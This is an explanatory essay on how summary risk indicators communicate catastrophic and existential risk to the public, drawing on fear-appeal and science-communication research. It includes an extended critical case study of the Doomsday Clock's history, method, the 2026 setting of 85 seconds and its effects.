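# Risk Indicators and Public Engagement with Catastrophic Technology Risk

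## What a risk indicator is and what it could change

A summary indicator is a single symbol, number, level or grade that condenses a judgement about a large and complex risk. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock whose hands are set by a panel of experts closer to or further from midnight. Since the 1940s, scientists and campaigners have produced many such indicators to tell the public how close the world is to disaster, at first from nuclear weapons and more recently from artificial intelligence. They usually hope that people who understand the danger will press governments to reduce it. It is hard to establish whether this works, because the disasters have not happened, so nobody can check the indicator against the outcome, and because public opinion changes for many reasons besides warnings.

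### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill or gravely harm people on a global or near-global scale. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition, and only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk more narrowly, limiting it to outcomes "that would result in human extinction".

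Philosophers disagree about the wider definition too. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, among other things, whether to judge an event by how the future actually turns out or by what one could expect at the time. If a war destroyed most of civilisation and the survivors happened to rebuild everything in a thousand years, the war would not be an existential catastrophe judged by its outcome, but it might well be one judged by the prospects on the day it ended. So two people who both put the probability of "existential catastrophe" at 10 per cent may have different events in mind.

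An insurer can estimate next year's road deaths from past records, but nobody can estimate the probability of extinction that way. Seth Baum explains in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the most severe global catastrophes have never happened, so data on past events cannot supply their probability. A run of safe years is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Some eighty years have passed without a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. If the risk had been 3.7 per cent each year, the chance of eighty safe years would still have been about one in twenty (0.963 to the power of 80). By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore only just counts against a yearly risk of 3.7 per cent, and it is also consistent with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent.

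Past experience is misleading as well as sparse for disasters that would leave nobody to record them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that any observer must find that their own species has survived so far. A simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) measures the resulting bias. Let P be the probability that a given type of catastrophe occurred in some past period, and Q the probability that such a catastrophe, if it occurred, would have prevented human observers from ever existing. Observers then exist in histories with no catastrophe, which have probability 1 − P, and in histories with a catastrophe that spared their line, which have probability P(1 − Q). The share of observed histories that contain a catastrophe is therefore P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ), which is smaller than P whenever Q is above zero. If P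 is 0.5 and Q is 0.9, a catastrophe occurs in half of all histories but in only one in eleven of those with observers, who would therefore underestimate its probability by a factor of 5.5.

That leaves models, analogies and expert opinion. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) collects 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard and finds advantages and drawbacks in every method behind them. Any indicator of such a risk depends on somebody's judgement. Indicators differ mainly in where that judgement enters and how much of it an outsider can inspect.

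### Four kinds of indicator

The simplest kind of risk indicator is a symbol that a group sets by judgement, like the Doomsday Clock. The group discusses the state of the world and agrees on a setting, with no formula linking the evidence to the result. Readers can see from the setting whether the members are more worried than last time, which is useful to readers who trust them. The minutes are not a unit of risk, so moving the hands from four minutes before midnight to two does not mean the probability of catastrophe has doubled.

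A graded scale has levels with published definitions. On the hurricane scale, for example, a storm with sustained winds of 111 miles an hour is in category 3, and any two meteorologists with the same reading will put it in that category. Experts use most of their judgement beforehand, when they set the boundaries between levels. A graded scale needs something to measure or an event to classify, and there may be neither when a danger is still only a possibility.

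A composite index combines scores for several factors using a rule, and the rule can matter more than the scores. Suppose a panel rates five dangers from 1 to 10, giving four of them a 2 and the last a 10. The index is 3.6 if the panel averages the scores and 10 if it takes the highest. An average makes sense when good performance in one area can offset bad performance in another, and the maximum makes sense when any single failure would be fatal. Someone who sees only the index cannot tell which assumption the panel made.

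A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number. In discussions of AI, p(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. Unlike the position of a clock hand, a probability has a definite meaning, and one can compare it with other probabilities or use it to calculate an expected loss. If a forecaster gives each of hundreds of ordinary events a 10 per cent chance, we can check whether about a tenth of them happen, but we can't test an estimate of extinction this way. Non-experts also have estimates of extinction risk. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies in the United States and China, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent.

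### From a warning to a result

Communication researchers have long treated persuasion as a series of steps. The social psychologist William McGuire, whose scheme The Communication Initiative summarises, identified twelve, beginning with exposure to the message and attention to it. For warnings about catastrophic risk a shorter list will do:

1. Reach: how many people the message gets to.
2. Awareness: whether a person knows of the risk or names it unprompted.
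3. Concern: how worried a person says they are.
4. Salience: how highly people rank the issue against the other problems they care about.
5. Support for a policy, such as a treaty or a ban.
6. Personal action, such as voting on the issue, writing to a representative or joining a protest.
7. Policy change.

Losses at each step compound quickly. If a message reaches half the population, and half the people at each step go on to the next, fewer than 2 per cent will take personal action. The steps do not always happen in this order. A minister may act on an indicator that few voters have heard of, and a protest can raise salience among people the original warning never reached.

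Concern about a risk is easy to confuse with its salience, or how readily it comes to mind. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that participants considered preventing extinction a societal priority that deserved far more resources, but they were answering questions about extinction. A person can sincerely hold that view and still mention rent and hospitals, rather than extinction, when asked an open question about the country's problems.

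A public campaign can raise awareness much more than it changes behaviour. In 1991 the United States began a national effort, 5 A Day for Better Health, to persuade people to eat at least five servings of vegetables and fruit daily. *Changes in vegetable and fruit consumption and awareness among US adults* (Stables, Subar and colleagues, 2002) compared national telephone surveys from 1991 and 1997. Awareness of the message rose from 7.7 to 19.2 per cent, and knowledge of the programme from 2.0 to 17.8 per cent, but the share of adults who reported eating five servings rose only from 23.4 to 25.8 per cent. Even that small gain is doubtful. *Have Americans Increased Their Fruit and Vegetable Intake?* (Casagrande, Wang and colleagues, 2007) used interviews in which people listed everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and found that 11 per cent met the official guidelines for both fruit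 and vegetables in 1988–1994, and the same share did in 1999–2002.

This pattern is common in health campaigns. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a review of earlier reviews, reports evidence that campaigns can change awareness and social norms, but there is less evidence, and it is less consistent, for outcomes further removed from the message. Eating a carrot is also easy and requires no agreement with anyone else, whereas a citizen who has become worried about nuclear war or AI has no comparable action to take.

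### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message meant to change attitudes or behaviour by stressing a danger. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to such messages, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), and applied it to technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

In the model, a person who meets a warning first appraises the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, the process ends there. If it seems serious, the person appraises efficacy, which is whether the recommended remedy works and whether they can carry it out. When efficacy also seems high, people act to reduce the danger, which Witte calls danger control. For example, someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will wear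 it. When efficacy seems low, people control their fear instead. If they think it is too late to do anything about skin cancer, they will avoid the subject, play down the danger or decide that the messenger is manipulating them.

The tipping point comes when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. For someone who moderately believes in the remedy, a more alarming message helps up to that point and backfires beyond it. If the model is right, campaigners who make a warning starker every year without offering a better remedy may lose people they had already persuaded.

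Perceived threat can also be too low to prompt action. In 1988 American health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded. Witte attributes this to people's belief that the danger was slight and their own homes were safer than average. Witte classifies nuclear fallout, reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology as hazards that combine high threat with low efficacy. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, European governments tried to reassure people about their own countries' reactors. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know about measures to protect the public.

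The theory fits catastrophic risk imperfectly because its standard examples have remedies that one person can apply, and nuclear war does not. For such risks, efficacy has to mean believing that a collective remedy works and that one can help bring it about. This changes which responses count as good. Witte lists angry protests by people who live beside a reactor as a way of controlling fear, but if only the government can close the reactor, protest looks much more like an attempt to control the danger.

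The evidence is also stronger for the model's predictions about action than for those about fear and avoidance. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) supports the general claim that strong fear changes behaviour most when efficacy is high, but *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), which tested the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, found support only for the predictions about action. Still, the model identifies a gap in most summary indicators, such as a clock face or a percentage, which convey a threat but, on their own, offer no remedy.

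### Informing the public or deliberating with it

Many public warnings are based on the assumption that people fail to respond because they do not know enough, and that experts should fill the gap. Critics call this the deficit model and often trace it to a 1985 report on public understanding of science by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Nerlich (2017) went back to the early texts and found nothing in that report that denigrated the public. Nerlich found the deficit model in later articles by social scientists, one of the earliest being a 1988 paper by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne.

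Wynne's best-known evidence comes from interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl in May 1986. As Wynne recounts in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, scientists first told the farmers that there would be no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, supposedly for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which hold caesium tightly, but in the acid peat of the hills it stayed mobile, passed back into the grass and contaminated the lambs again. The scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillside would lose condition in pens and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for the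 reason the farmers had given.

On Wynne's reading, the farmers understood what the experts said but distrusted them because of their record, which included decades of secrecy about a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site. The case shows that distrust can be reasonable, but it is weak evidence that knowledge is unimportant, because it concerns one community with specialist knowledge of its own and an unusually bad history with the nuclear industry. Sturgis and Allum tested both views with quantitative methods and found that knowledge clearly helps to determine attitudes to science, though in more complicated ways than the deficit model implies. Wynne (2008) replied to other critics that they had misread his argument, which was aimed at the habit of explaining public dissent by public ignorance.

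The alternative is two-way deliberation. In a citizens' panel, for example, lay people, often chosen by lot, hear evidence, question experts, discuss the matter among themselves and report their conclusions. A campaign on the deficit model succeeds when public beliefs move towards those of the experts, whereas a deliberation can succeed even if the participants end up disagreeing with the experts about which risks are worth running. The experts may learn something too, as the scientists in Cumbria could have learned about fences. People disagree about how much weight such conclusions deserve. Summary indicators mostly belong to the deficit model, since a small group decides on the setting and everybody else is told what it is.

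### How to tell whether a warning worked

The weakest evidence that a warning changed opinion is a shift in opinion after the warning appeared. In the 5 A Day surveys, average fruit and vegetable consumption was significantly higher in 1997 than in 1991, but when Stables and colleagues adjusted for demographic changes, the increase remained significant only among Hispanic people and non-smokers. Silva, Etilé and Jamet studied household purchases under a later 5-a-day campaign. The fruit and vegetables available to each person rose by 0.9 portions a day between 2002 and 2010, but the researchers attributed only 43 per cent of the rise to the campaign. That estimate depends on how well their statistical model accounts for other changes over the period.

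A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions before and after they see a message. This avoids differences caused by surveying different people, but the news may have changed between the two surveys, and someone who has just watched a film about nuclear war can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear.

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, and outside events affect them equally. Suppose the share of people who are concerned rises from 40 to 52 per cent among those who read a warning, and from 40 to 49 per cent among those who read an unrelated text. A before-and-after survey of the first group alone would put the warning's effect at 12 points, while comparing the two groups puts it at 3. With 1,000 people in each group,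 the margin of error on the difference between the final answers is a little over 4 points, so the warning may have had no effect.

Experiments also cannot measure how many people a message would reach in ordinary life, because researchers show it to every participant. They often collect answers within minutes, too early to tell whether the effect lasts. Researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to receive a warning, so the evidence on policy change has to come from history: the timing of decisions, documents from the period and the testimony of the people who made the decisions.

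## The Doomsday Clock

Midnight on the Doomsday Clock stands for a global catastrophe caused by humans. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit magazine, has published the Clock since 1947. On 27 January 2026, its experts set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far. The Clock is the longest-running test of whether a symbol set by expert judgement can inform the public, and whether anybody acts on it.

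### From magazine cover to annual event

Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin in 1945. Kennette Benedict, its executive director from 2005 to 2015, tells the story in *Kennette Benedict's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The president of the University of Chicago gave $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's for a conference on the bomb and for the new publication, which began as a mimeographed newsletter. By 1947 the editors wanted a magazine that ordinary people would read. They could not pay a designer, so the co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project physicist, to draw the cover of the June issue for free.

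Langsdorf first thought of using the symbol for uranium. But the physicists around her were urgently debating what they had made and what they owed the public, and she drew the last quarter of a clock face to suggest that little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. *The Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2017) quotes her as saying that she put the minute hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye". The first setting was therefore not based on an assessment of risk, although every later setting has been a move from it.

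At first, nobody planned to move the hand. The scientists wanted international control of nuclear energy, and until they got it they saw no reason to think the danger had changed. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Bulletin moved the Clock to three minutes to midnight. In *The Doomsday Clockwork*, a set of answers to common questions, Benedict credits this decision to Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's Russian-born founding editor, but in the museum interview Benedict said that nobody knows who made the decision. Rabinowitch certainly decided the later settings. He was a scientist active in the international disarmament movement, talked constantly with experts inside and outside governments, and explained each change in the magazine.

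Rabinowitch died in 1973. According to Benedict's answers, the Science and Security Board then took over the Clock, but that board did not yet exist under that name. The Bulletin's page on its *Science and Security Board* traces it to a 2008 vote that split the old Board of Directors in two. Benedict had pressed for the split. One board would look after money and communications, and the other, made up of experts, would advise the editors and set the Clock. News reports are consistent with this account. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007) credits that year's decision to the Board of Directors, while Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010) credits the next one to the Science and Security Board.

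For the Clock's first fifty years, the Bulletin moved it with little publicity. The Bulletin held its first press conference about the Clock in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and the MacArthur Foundation, where Benedict then worked, paid for it. Benedict describes what followed in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025), a conversation with the magazine's editor. The foundation's communications staff "drooled over" the Clock, which helped persuade Benedict to take the job in 2005. The design firm Pentagram redrew the Clock for free, and in January 2007 the Bulletin unveiled it simultaneously in Washington and London, with the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees taking part. CNN broadcast the event live. The modern Clock, with its yearly televised announcement, dates from then.

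### How the board chooses a time

The Science and Security Board meets twice a year. Its members in 2024 included physicists, climate scientists, specialists in biosecurity and nuclear strategy, a retired Air Force general and Jerry Brown, the former governor of California. They track measures such as the number and type of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the acidity of the oceans and the rate of sea-level rise. They also consider things that are harder to measure, such as whether governments are keeping their agreements. They consult the Board of Sponsors, a larger group of eminent supporters that included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. The members usually decide in November where to set the clock and announce the time in January.

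Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, said in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* that members discuss each question at great length and converge on a number that is "frankly arbitrary". Rachel Bronson, Benedict's successor, described in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* how uncomfortable this process is for specialists. A climate scientist may know very little about another member's field, yet the Bulletin asks all of them to drop nuance and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

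Even the parts that look measurable depend on judgement. Robert Socolow, a Princeton engineer on the board, said at a town hall that the board judges climate risk more by the world's capacity to respond to rising carbon dioxide than by the level of the gas (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists Speak at Doomsday Clock Town Hall*, The Hoya). This helps explain why the board moved the hand back a minute in January 2010. Carbon dioxide was still accumulating, but governments had just agreed in Copenhagen to limit warming to 2 degrees, and the United States and Russia were negotiating cuts in their arsenals.

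Benedict compares the board to a doctor who reads the laboratory results, talks to the patient and the family, and then makes a diagnosis. The comparison describes the method fairly, but the board has only one patient, so it lacks the feedback a doctor gets from seeing many patients and finding out which diagnoses were wrong.

Outsiders cannot retrace how the Bulletin's board sets the clock. In 2022 a team of Stanford undergraduates preparing for an ethics competition spent hours in the Bulletin's archives trying to work out how the board converts events into seconds. *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022), published in the Bulletin, describes the attempt. Vaidyanathan, the team's coach, was a research assistant to a board member and began by defending the board. The students accepted that the members had thought carefully, but could not tell how many seconds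 they had added for one American administration or taken off for the next. The team's captain, Sarah Yribarren, concluded that the members had found "the general vibe" and "put a number for the vibe". Asked for a more accurate time, she laughed and suggested four minutes. The Bulletin publishes no rule for setting the time, so nobody could show that her answer was worse than 100 seconds.

### From nuclear weapons to everything else

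Until 2007 the Clock was about nuclear war. That January the directors added climate change, which they called "nearly as dire" as nuclear weapons. Bronson, writing for the Kroc Institute (2023), a peace research centre, described this as one of the most controversial decisions the organisation had made. The Clock now measured how close humanity was to destroying itself with any technology, not just nuclear weapons. This distinction didn't matter in 1947, when nuclear weapons were the only technology that could do so.

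Some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* objected that including climate change would dilute the Clock's message. Benedict answered that the founders had worried about dangerous technology in general, and that the magazine had run a cover story on global warming in 1978. That is good evidence about the Bulletin's mission, but it does not settle whether one hand can represent both dangers. A nuclear exchange could destroy a civilisation within hours, while climate change does its damage gradually over decades. If nuclear risk fell in a year when climate policy failed, the board might leave the hand where it was, and readers would not learn that anything had changed.

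Biological threats and disruptive technologies followed. John Mecklin, the editor, recalls that the magazine covered nuclear, climate and biosecurity issues when he arrived in 2011, and that the biosecurity category later grew broad enough to include artificial intelligence. The table lists the main settings, with the chief reasons given in the Bulletin's timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

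| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Collapse of US–Soviet dialogue |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; START arms treaty |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | Indian and Pakistani tests |
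| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean test; climate change |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Copenhagen climate talks; US–Russian arms talks |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Weapons modernisation; weak climate policy |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear danger, climate change, disinformation |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers; leaders' rejection of negotiation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Failure of leaders to change course |
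| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry; failure of leadership |

The 1991 setting of seventeen minutes to midnight was, as Benedict puts it, "off the chart", because Langsdorf had drawn only the last fifteen minutes of the hour.

### The 2026 statement

*It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the board's reasons for the latest move, beginning with aggressive and nationalistic behaviour by Russia, China, the United States and others. The board also lists three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons), record carbon dioxide levels, and the possibility that somebody will create "mirror life", synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such cells might escape the controls that keep ordinary microbes in check.

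In the statement, the board presents artificial intelligence mostly as something that makes these other dangers worse. It fears that people will use AI to design pathogens against which humans have no effective defence, and that AI will speed up disinformation and damage the public debate needed for any remedy. It criticises the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety. A companion essay, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), gives more detail on military uses. The board considers AI for logistics and planning relatively benign and is much more worried about AI in nuclear command and control. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might well become part of the systems that inform it. The board replies that a human who relies too heavily on a system nobody can inspect is a weak safeguard.

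Neither text discusses the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, which is the danger most people have in mind when they give a p(doom). Mecklin does talk of the Bulletin covering the idea of a superintelligence that might "turn us all into pets or kill us all", and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has given the magazine significant funding for a year of reporting on AI. But the 85 seconds is not a verdict on the risk of extinction from AI, because the board did not write about that danger.

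The board asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command and control, and asks all countries to cooperate against AI-aided biological weapons. It also wants renewed American–Russian talks on arsenals, a continued halt to explosive nuclear tests, and steps to prevent mirror life, and it wants the US Congress to resist the president's policy on renewable energy. Almost all of these requests are for governments. The board addresses citizens in one sentence, which tells them to insist that their leaders act.

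The clock's hands had not moved again by late 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* issue page still showed the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, and Talker News, in *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026), expected the next announcement in January.

### What 85 seconds means

Converting the Clock's setting into a probability requires choosing a rule, and different rules give very different answers. If the risk is inversely proportional to the time left, it rose twelvefold between 1991 (17 minutes, or 1,020 seconds) and 2026 (85 seconds), and by just under 5 per cent when the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85. If the risk equals the share of the final hour that has already passed, it was 72 per cent in 1991 and 98 per cent in 2026, and the latest move added about a tenth of a percentage point. The Bulletin doesn't endorse any such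 rule, and nothing it publishes favours either of these. Benedict writes that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool".

The Clock's settings can still be read as a ranking, in which a time nearer midnight means a more dangerous world. Krauss defends only this reading, saying that readers should ignore the absolute value and look at the "derivative", meaning whether the hand has moved forwards or back. That is reasonable from one January to the next, because largely the same people are judging largely the same list of dangers.

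Over longer periods, even the order of the readings is unreliable. When the board set the Clock at three minutes to midnight in 2015, The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* pointed out that the Clock had last stood there in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons, compared with about 16,000 in 2015. Both readings could be right, because the later one included climate change and because fewer weapons in worse hands may be more dangerous, but they don't measure the same thing.

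Benedict explained the 2015 setting by saying that arms reductions had stalled under Barack Obama, who had spoken of a world free of nuclear weapons, and that governments were doing little about the climate. The board was comparing the world with what it had hoped leaders would achieve, as well as with the world of the year before. It gave "failure of leadership" as its reason again in 2026. A setting that partly reflects disappointment will look worse after a period of high hopes, even if the physical danger is the same. Yet in 2020 the board told the public that the international situation was more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War, although in the six decades between, the people setting the clock had changed more than once and midnight had been redefined.

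The Clock also has little room left for large moves. The 1949 move took off four minutes, while the moves since 2018 have taken off 20 seconds, 10 seconds, one second and four seconds. With 85 seconds left, the board could no longer mark a deterioration like that of 1949 with a move of the same size, because the hand would pass midnight. When the hand stood at three minutes, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* asked whether the keepers would "have to start inching forward in seconds". In 2018, Krauss admitted that "real estate" was shrinking and predicted smaller steps, because people want some space left between the present and doomsday.

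The board's explanation of its one-second move in 2025 made matters worse. Because the world was already so close to the edge, the board said, the public should take even a single second as "an indication of extreme danger". That makes it hard to say what a four-second move signals. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of nuclear non-proliferation policy, raised the same difficulty the day before the 2026 announcement, asking in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), "What does it mean to go from 89 seconds to 75 seconds?" The Clock can now register good news far better than bad, because the hand has plenty of room to move back but little to move forward.

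### Seven minutes to midnight in October 1962

The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis, which is the most damaging fact about it as a measure of danger. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the United States and the Soviet Union were closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight until 1963, when it moved back to twelve.

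The Bulletin has given two replies. Benedict says that outsiders knew too little at the time about the standoff or how it would end. That is true; the scientists could not have known, for instance, about Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against starting a war. Even a hostile critic, in UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020), grants that the crisis began and ended too quickly for the Clock to respond.

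The second reply, given by the Bulletin's staff in *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), is that the Clock follows trends, including leaders' capacity to deal with a crisis. The aftermath of October 1962 was encouraging because Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a treaty that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere. On this view, twelve minutes to midnight was a sensible judgement in 1963 about the years ahead.

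This answer is coherent, but it means the Clock can miss much of the danger. Rees, in an essay in the same collection, recalls that President Kennedy at one stage put the odds of war "somewhere between one-in-three and even". If the yearly risk of nuclear war were otherwise 1 per cent, it would take forty years to add up to the lower of those figures. A large part of the danger of the whole Cold War may therefore have fallen in a few days, which a clock that follows trends does not register. People who hear that it is 85 seconds to midnight are unlikely to suspect this. Even an expert can get this wrong. In Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), a critic of the 2026 setting wrongly remembers the Clock as having come closest to midnight during the Cuban crisis, and thinks that "made a certain kind of sense".

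Bronson told The Walrus, in *The Doomsday Clock*, that the board now reserves the right to move the hands at any time. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the board left them where they were, on the grounds that it had already taken the rising tension into account. The following January it moved them ten seconds forward, largely because of the war.

### Reach, and what lies beyond it

News of the Clock reaches a wide audience. More than 2,000 media outlets covered the January 2015 announcement within a few days, according to the University of Chicago. By late 2025 the Bulletin's website had roughly 600,000 readers a month, which Mecklin estimates is 15 or 20 times the number when he arrived. About half live outside the United States, and about half are under 35. Mecklin says people at parties don't recognise the magazine's name but recognise the Clock at once.

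Some of that growth came from other changes at the Bulletin, which gave up its print edition, put its archive online and hired people to make videos. People can also recognise the Clock without knowing about the danger. Benedict, who teaches at a university, says that students still "draw a blank" when asked how many nuclear weapons exist or what they could do. Some people who notice the announcement dismiss it. The critic at Lawyers, Guns & Money reported that people on his social media feed in January 2026 either didn't know what the new time meant or made fun of it.

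Evidence that the Clock changes policy is harder to find. Benedict claims that nuclear catastrophe has not happened "because national leaders have so far heeded warnings", but the order of events gives this little support. The Bulletin moved the hand back after the test ban treaty of 1963, the arms treaties of 1972 and 1987, and the signing of START in 1991, so each move recorded something governments had already done. In its own timeline, the Bulletin credits the 1987 treaty to Reagan, Gorbachev and public opposition in Western Europe to American missiles, and does not mention the Clock. The Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, one of the Bulletin's sponsors, wrote that participants in the Cuban missile crisis had convinced him that "we were all saved by sheer luck".

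In 2025 researchers published a correlation between the Clock's setting and mortality in the United States. This correlation cannot show that the Clock, or fear of it, affected anyone's health. The hand has moved back only once since 1991, so almost anything that has steadily risen or fallen since then will correlate with it, such as the number of mobile phones. Wars and economic crises can influence both the board's decisions and the death rate. There are also few independent observations, since the hand has moved only 27 times in nearly eighty years. National mortality data do not record whether the people who died had heard of the setting.

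A survey experiment would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one on the Clock. Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin in 2022 to study the Clock's effect on the public systematically. Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, asked 404 Media whether a plain statement by scientists about existential risk would have the same global reach as the Clock. It very probably would not. But to measure the clock face's effect on readers, researchers could easily give half of a sample the board's statement with the clock face and the other half the statement alone, then compare the two groups' concern, support for arms control and belief that arms control could work.

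Without such a study, people can only argue about how the Clock affects feelings. Krauss told The New Republic that people who see it may become too scared and depressed to do anything, or may get angry and vote, march or write letters. Witte's model of fear appeals predicts the first response when people see no remedy that works. Vaidyanathan takes this possibility seriously and mentions that the defence analyst Adam Mount has had to write to members of the public who had suicidal thoughts because they believed nuclear war was imminent. Benedict says the Bulletin advises citizens to learn about the dangers, talk about them and tell their representatives to stop spending money on nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. This advice is sensible, but most people see only the time on the Clock and not the accompanying text that contains the advice.

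### Alarm, politics and the case for keeping it

Juha Vuori, a political scientist, studied the Clock in *A Timely Prophet?* (2010) as an example of securitisation. In this theory, someone securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival, so that an audience will accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Governments usually do this on behalf of a nation. The Clock interested Vuori because the Bulletin uses a picture to do it on behalf of humanity. Whether an attempt at securitisation succeeds depends on the audience, and by that standard the Clock has mostly been an attempt. The Bulletin also wants fairly ordinary diplomacy, such as treaties and talks, so the usual worry about emergency politics applies to it less than to a government that declares an emergency.

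A stronger criticism is that the alarm itself is dangerous, as the title of The Conversation's *How the Doomsday Clock could help trigger the armageddon it warns of* (2018) suggests. A leader who believes that war is almost inevitable has a reason to strike first, and a public that believes it may accept a first strike. But governments have their own intelligence services and would probably not go to war because of the Clock. A more ordinary problem with permanent alarm is that people stop listening. Every move since 2010 has been towards midnight, and the 404 Media journalist, who has covered the announcement for a decade, admitted feeling "numb and cynical about it".

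Conservative critics think the Clock presents politics as science. Hot Air's *Retire the doomsday clock* (2016) quotes an opinion piece arguing that the Cold War was a political problem on which scientific expertise gave no authority, and that the nuclear freeze some scientists backed in the 1980s would have prolonged the arms race. A later essay in UnHerd criticizes the Bulletin for failing to keep the Clock separate from politics and ideology. The point about authority has some force, but it applies more to the physicists of 1947 than to the present board, which includes political scientists and former officials who specialize in security policy.

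In response to the charge of partisanship, Benedict wrote that by 2017 the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. There had in fact been 14 moves towards midnight and eight away, and the five moves since have all been towards it. Her claim about the parties was understated, because six of the eight moves away came under Republicans (one under Eisenhower, two under Nixon, one under Reagan and two under the elder Bush). That is hard to reconcile with simple hostility to one party. It does not show that the present board is impartial, though, because seven of the eight moves away happened before 1992, when different people set the Clock and it concerned only nuclear weapons.

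The wider remit has made the charge of partisanship harder to escape. A board that judges climate policy in the United States will criticise Republicans more often than Democrats, and in its 2026 statement the board attacked "President Trump's war on renewable energy". Its executive chair in 2024 was a former Democratic governor, and at least two other members had worked in the Obama White House. A Republican voter might reasonably wonder how much of the 85-second setting reflects science and how much reflects politics. Cirincione has the opposite complaint. He believes the greatest nuclear danger is that one man, whom he considers mentally unstable, has sole power to launch American weapons, and he correctly predicted that the board would avoid saying so for fear of looking partisan.

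Cirincione would still keep the Clock. He calls it probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk in the world, thinks "seconds away" describes the danger accurately, and notes that others have tried to devise a replacement but none has gained nearly as much traction. Asked how close the hand can get to midnight before the metaphor breaks down, Bell answered, "We go until midnight." Bell also sees the Clock as "a call to action" and reasons that there is time to fix the problems because it is not yet midnight.

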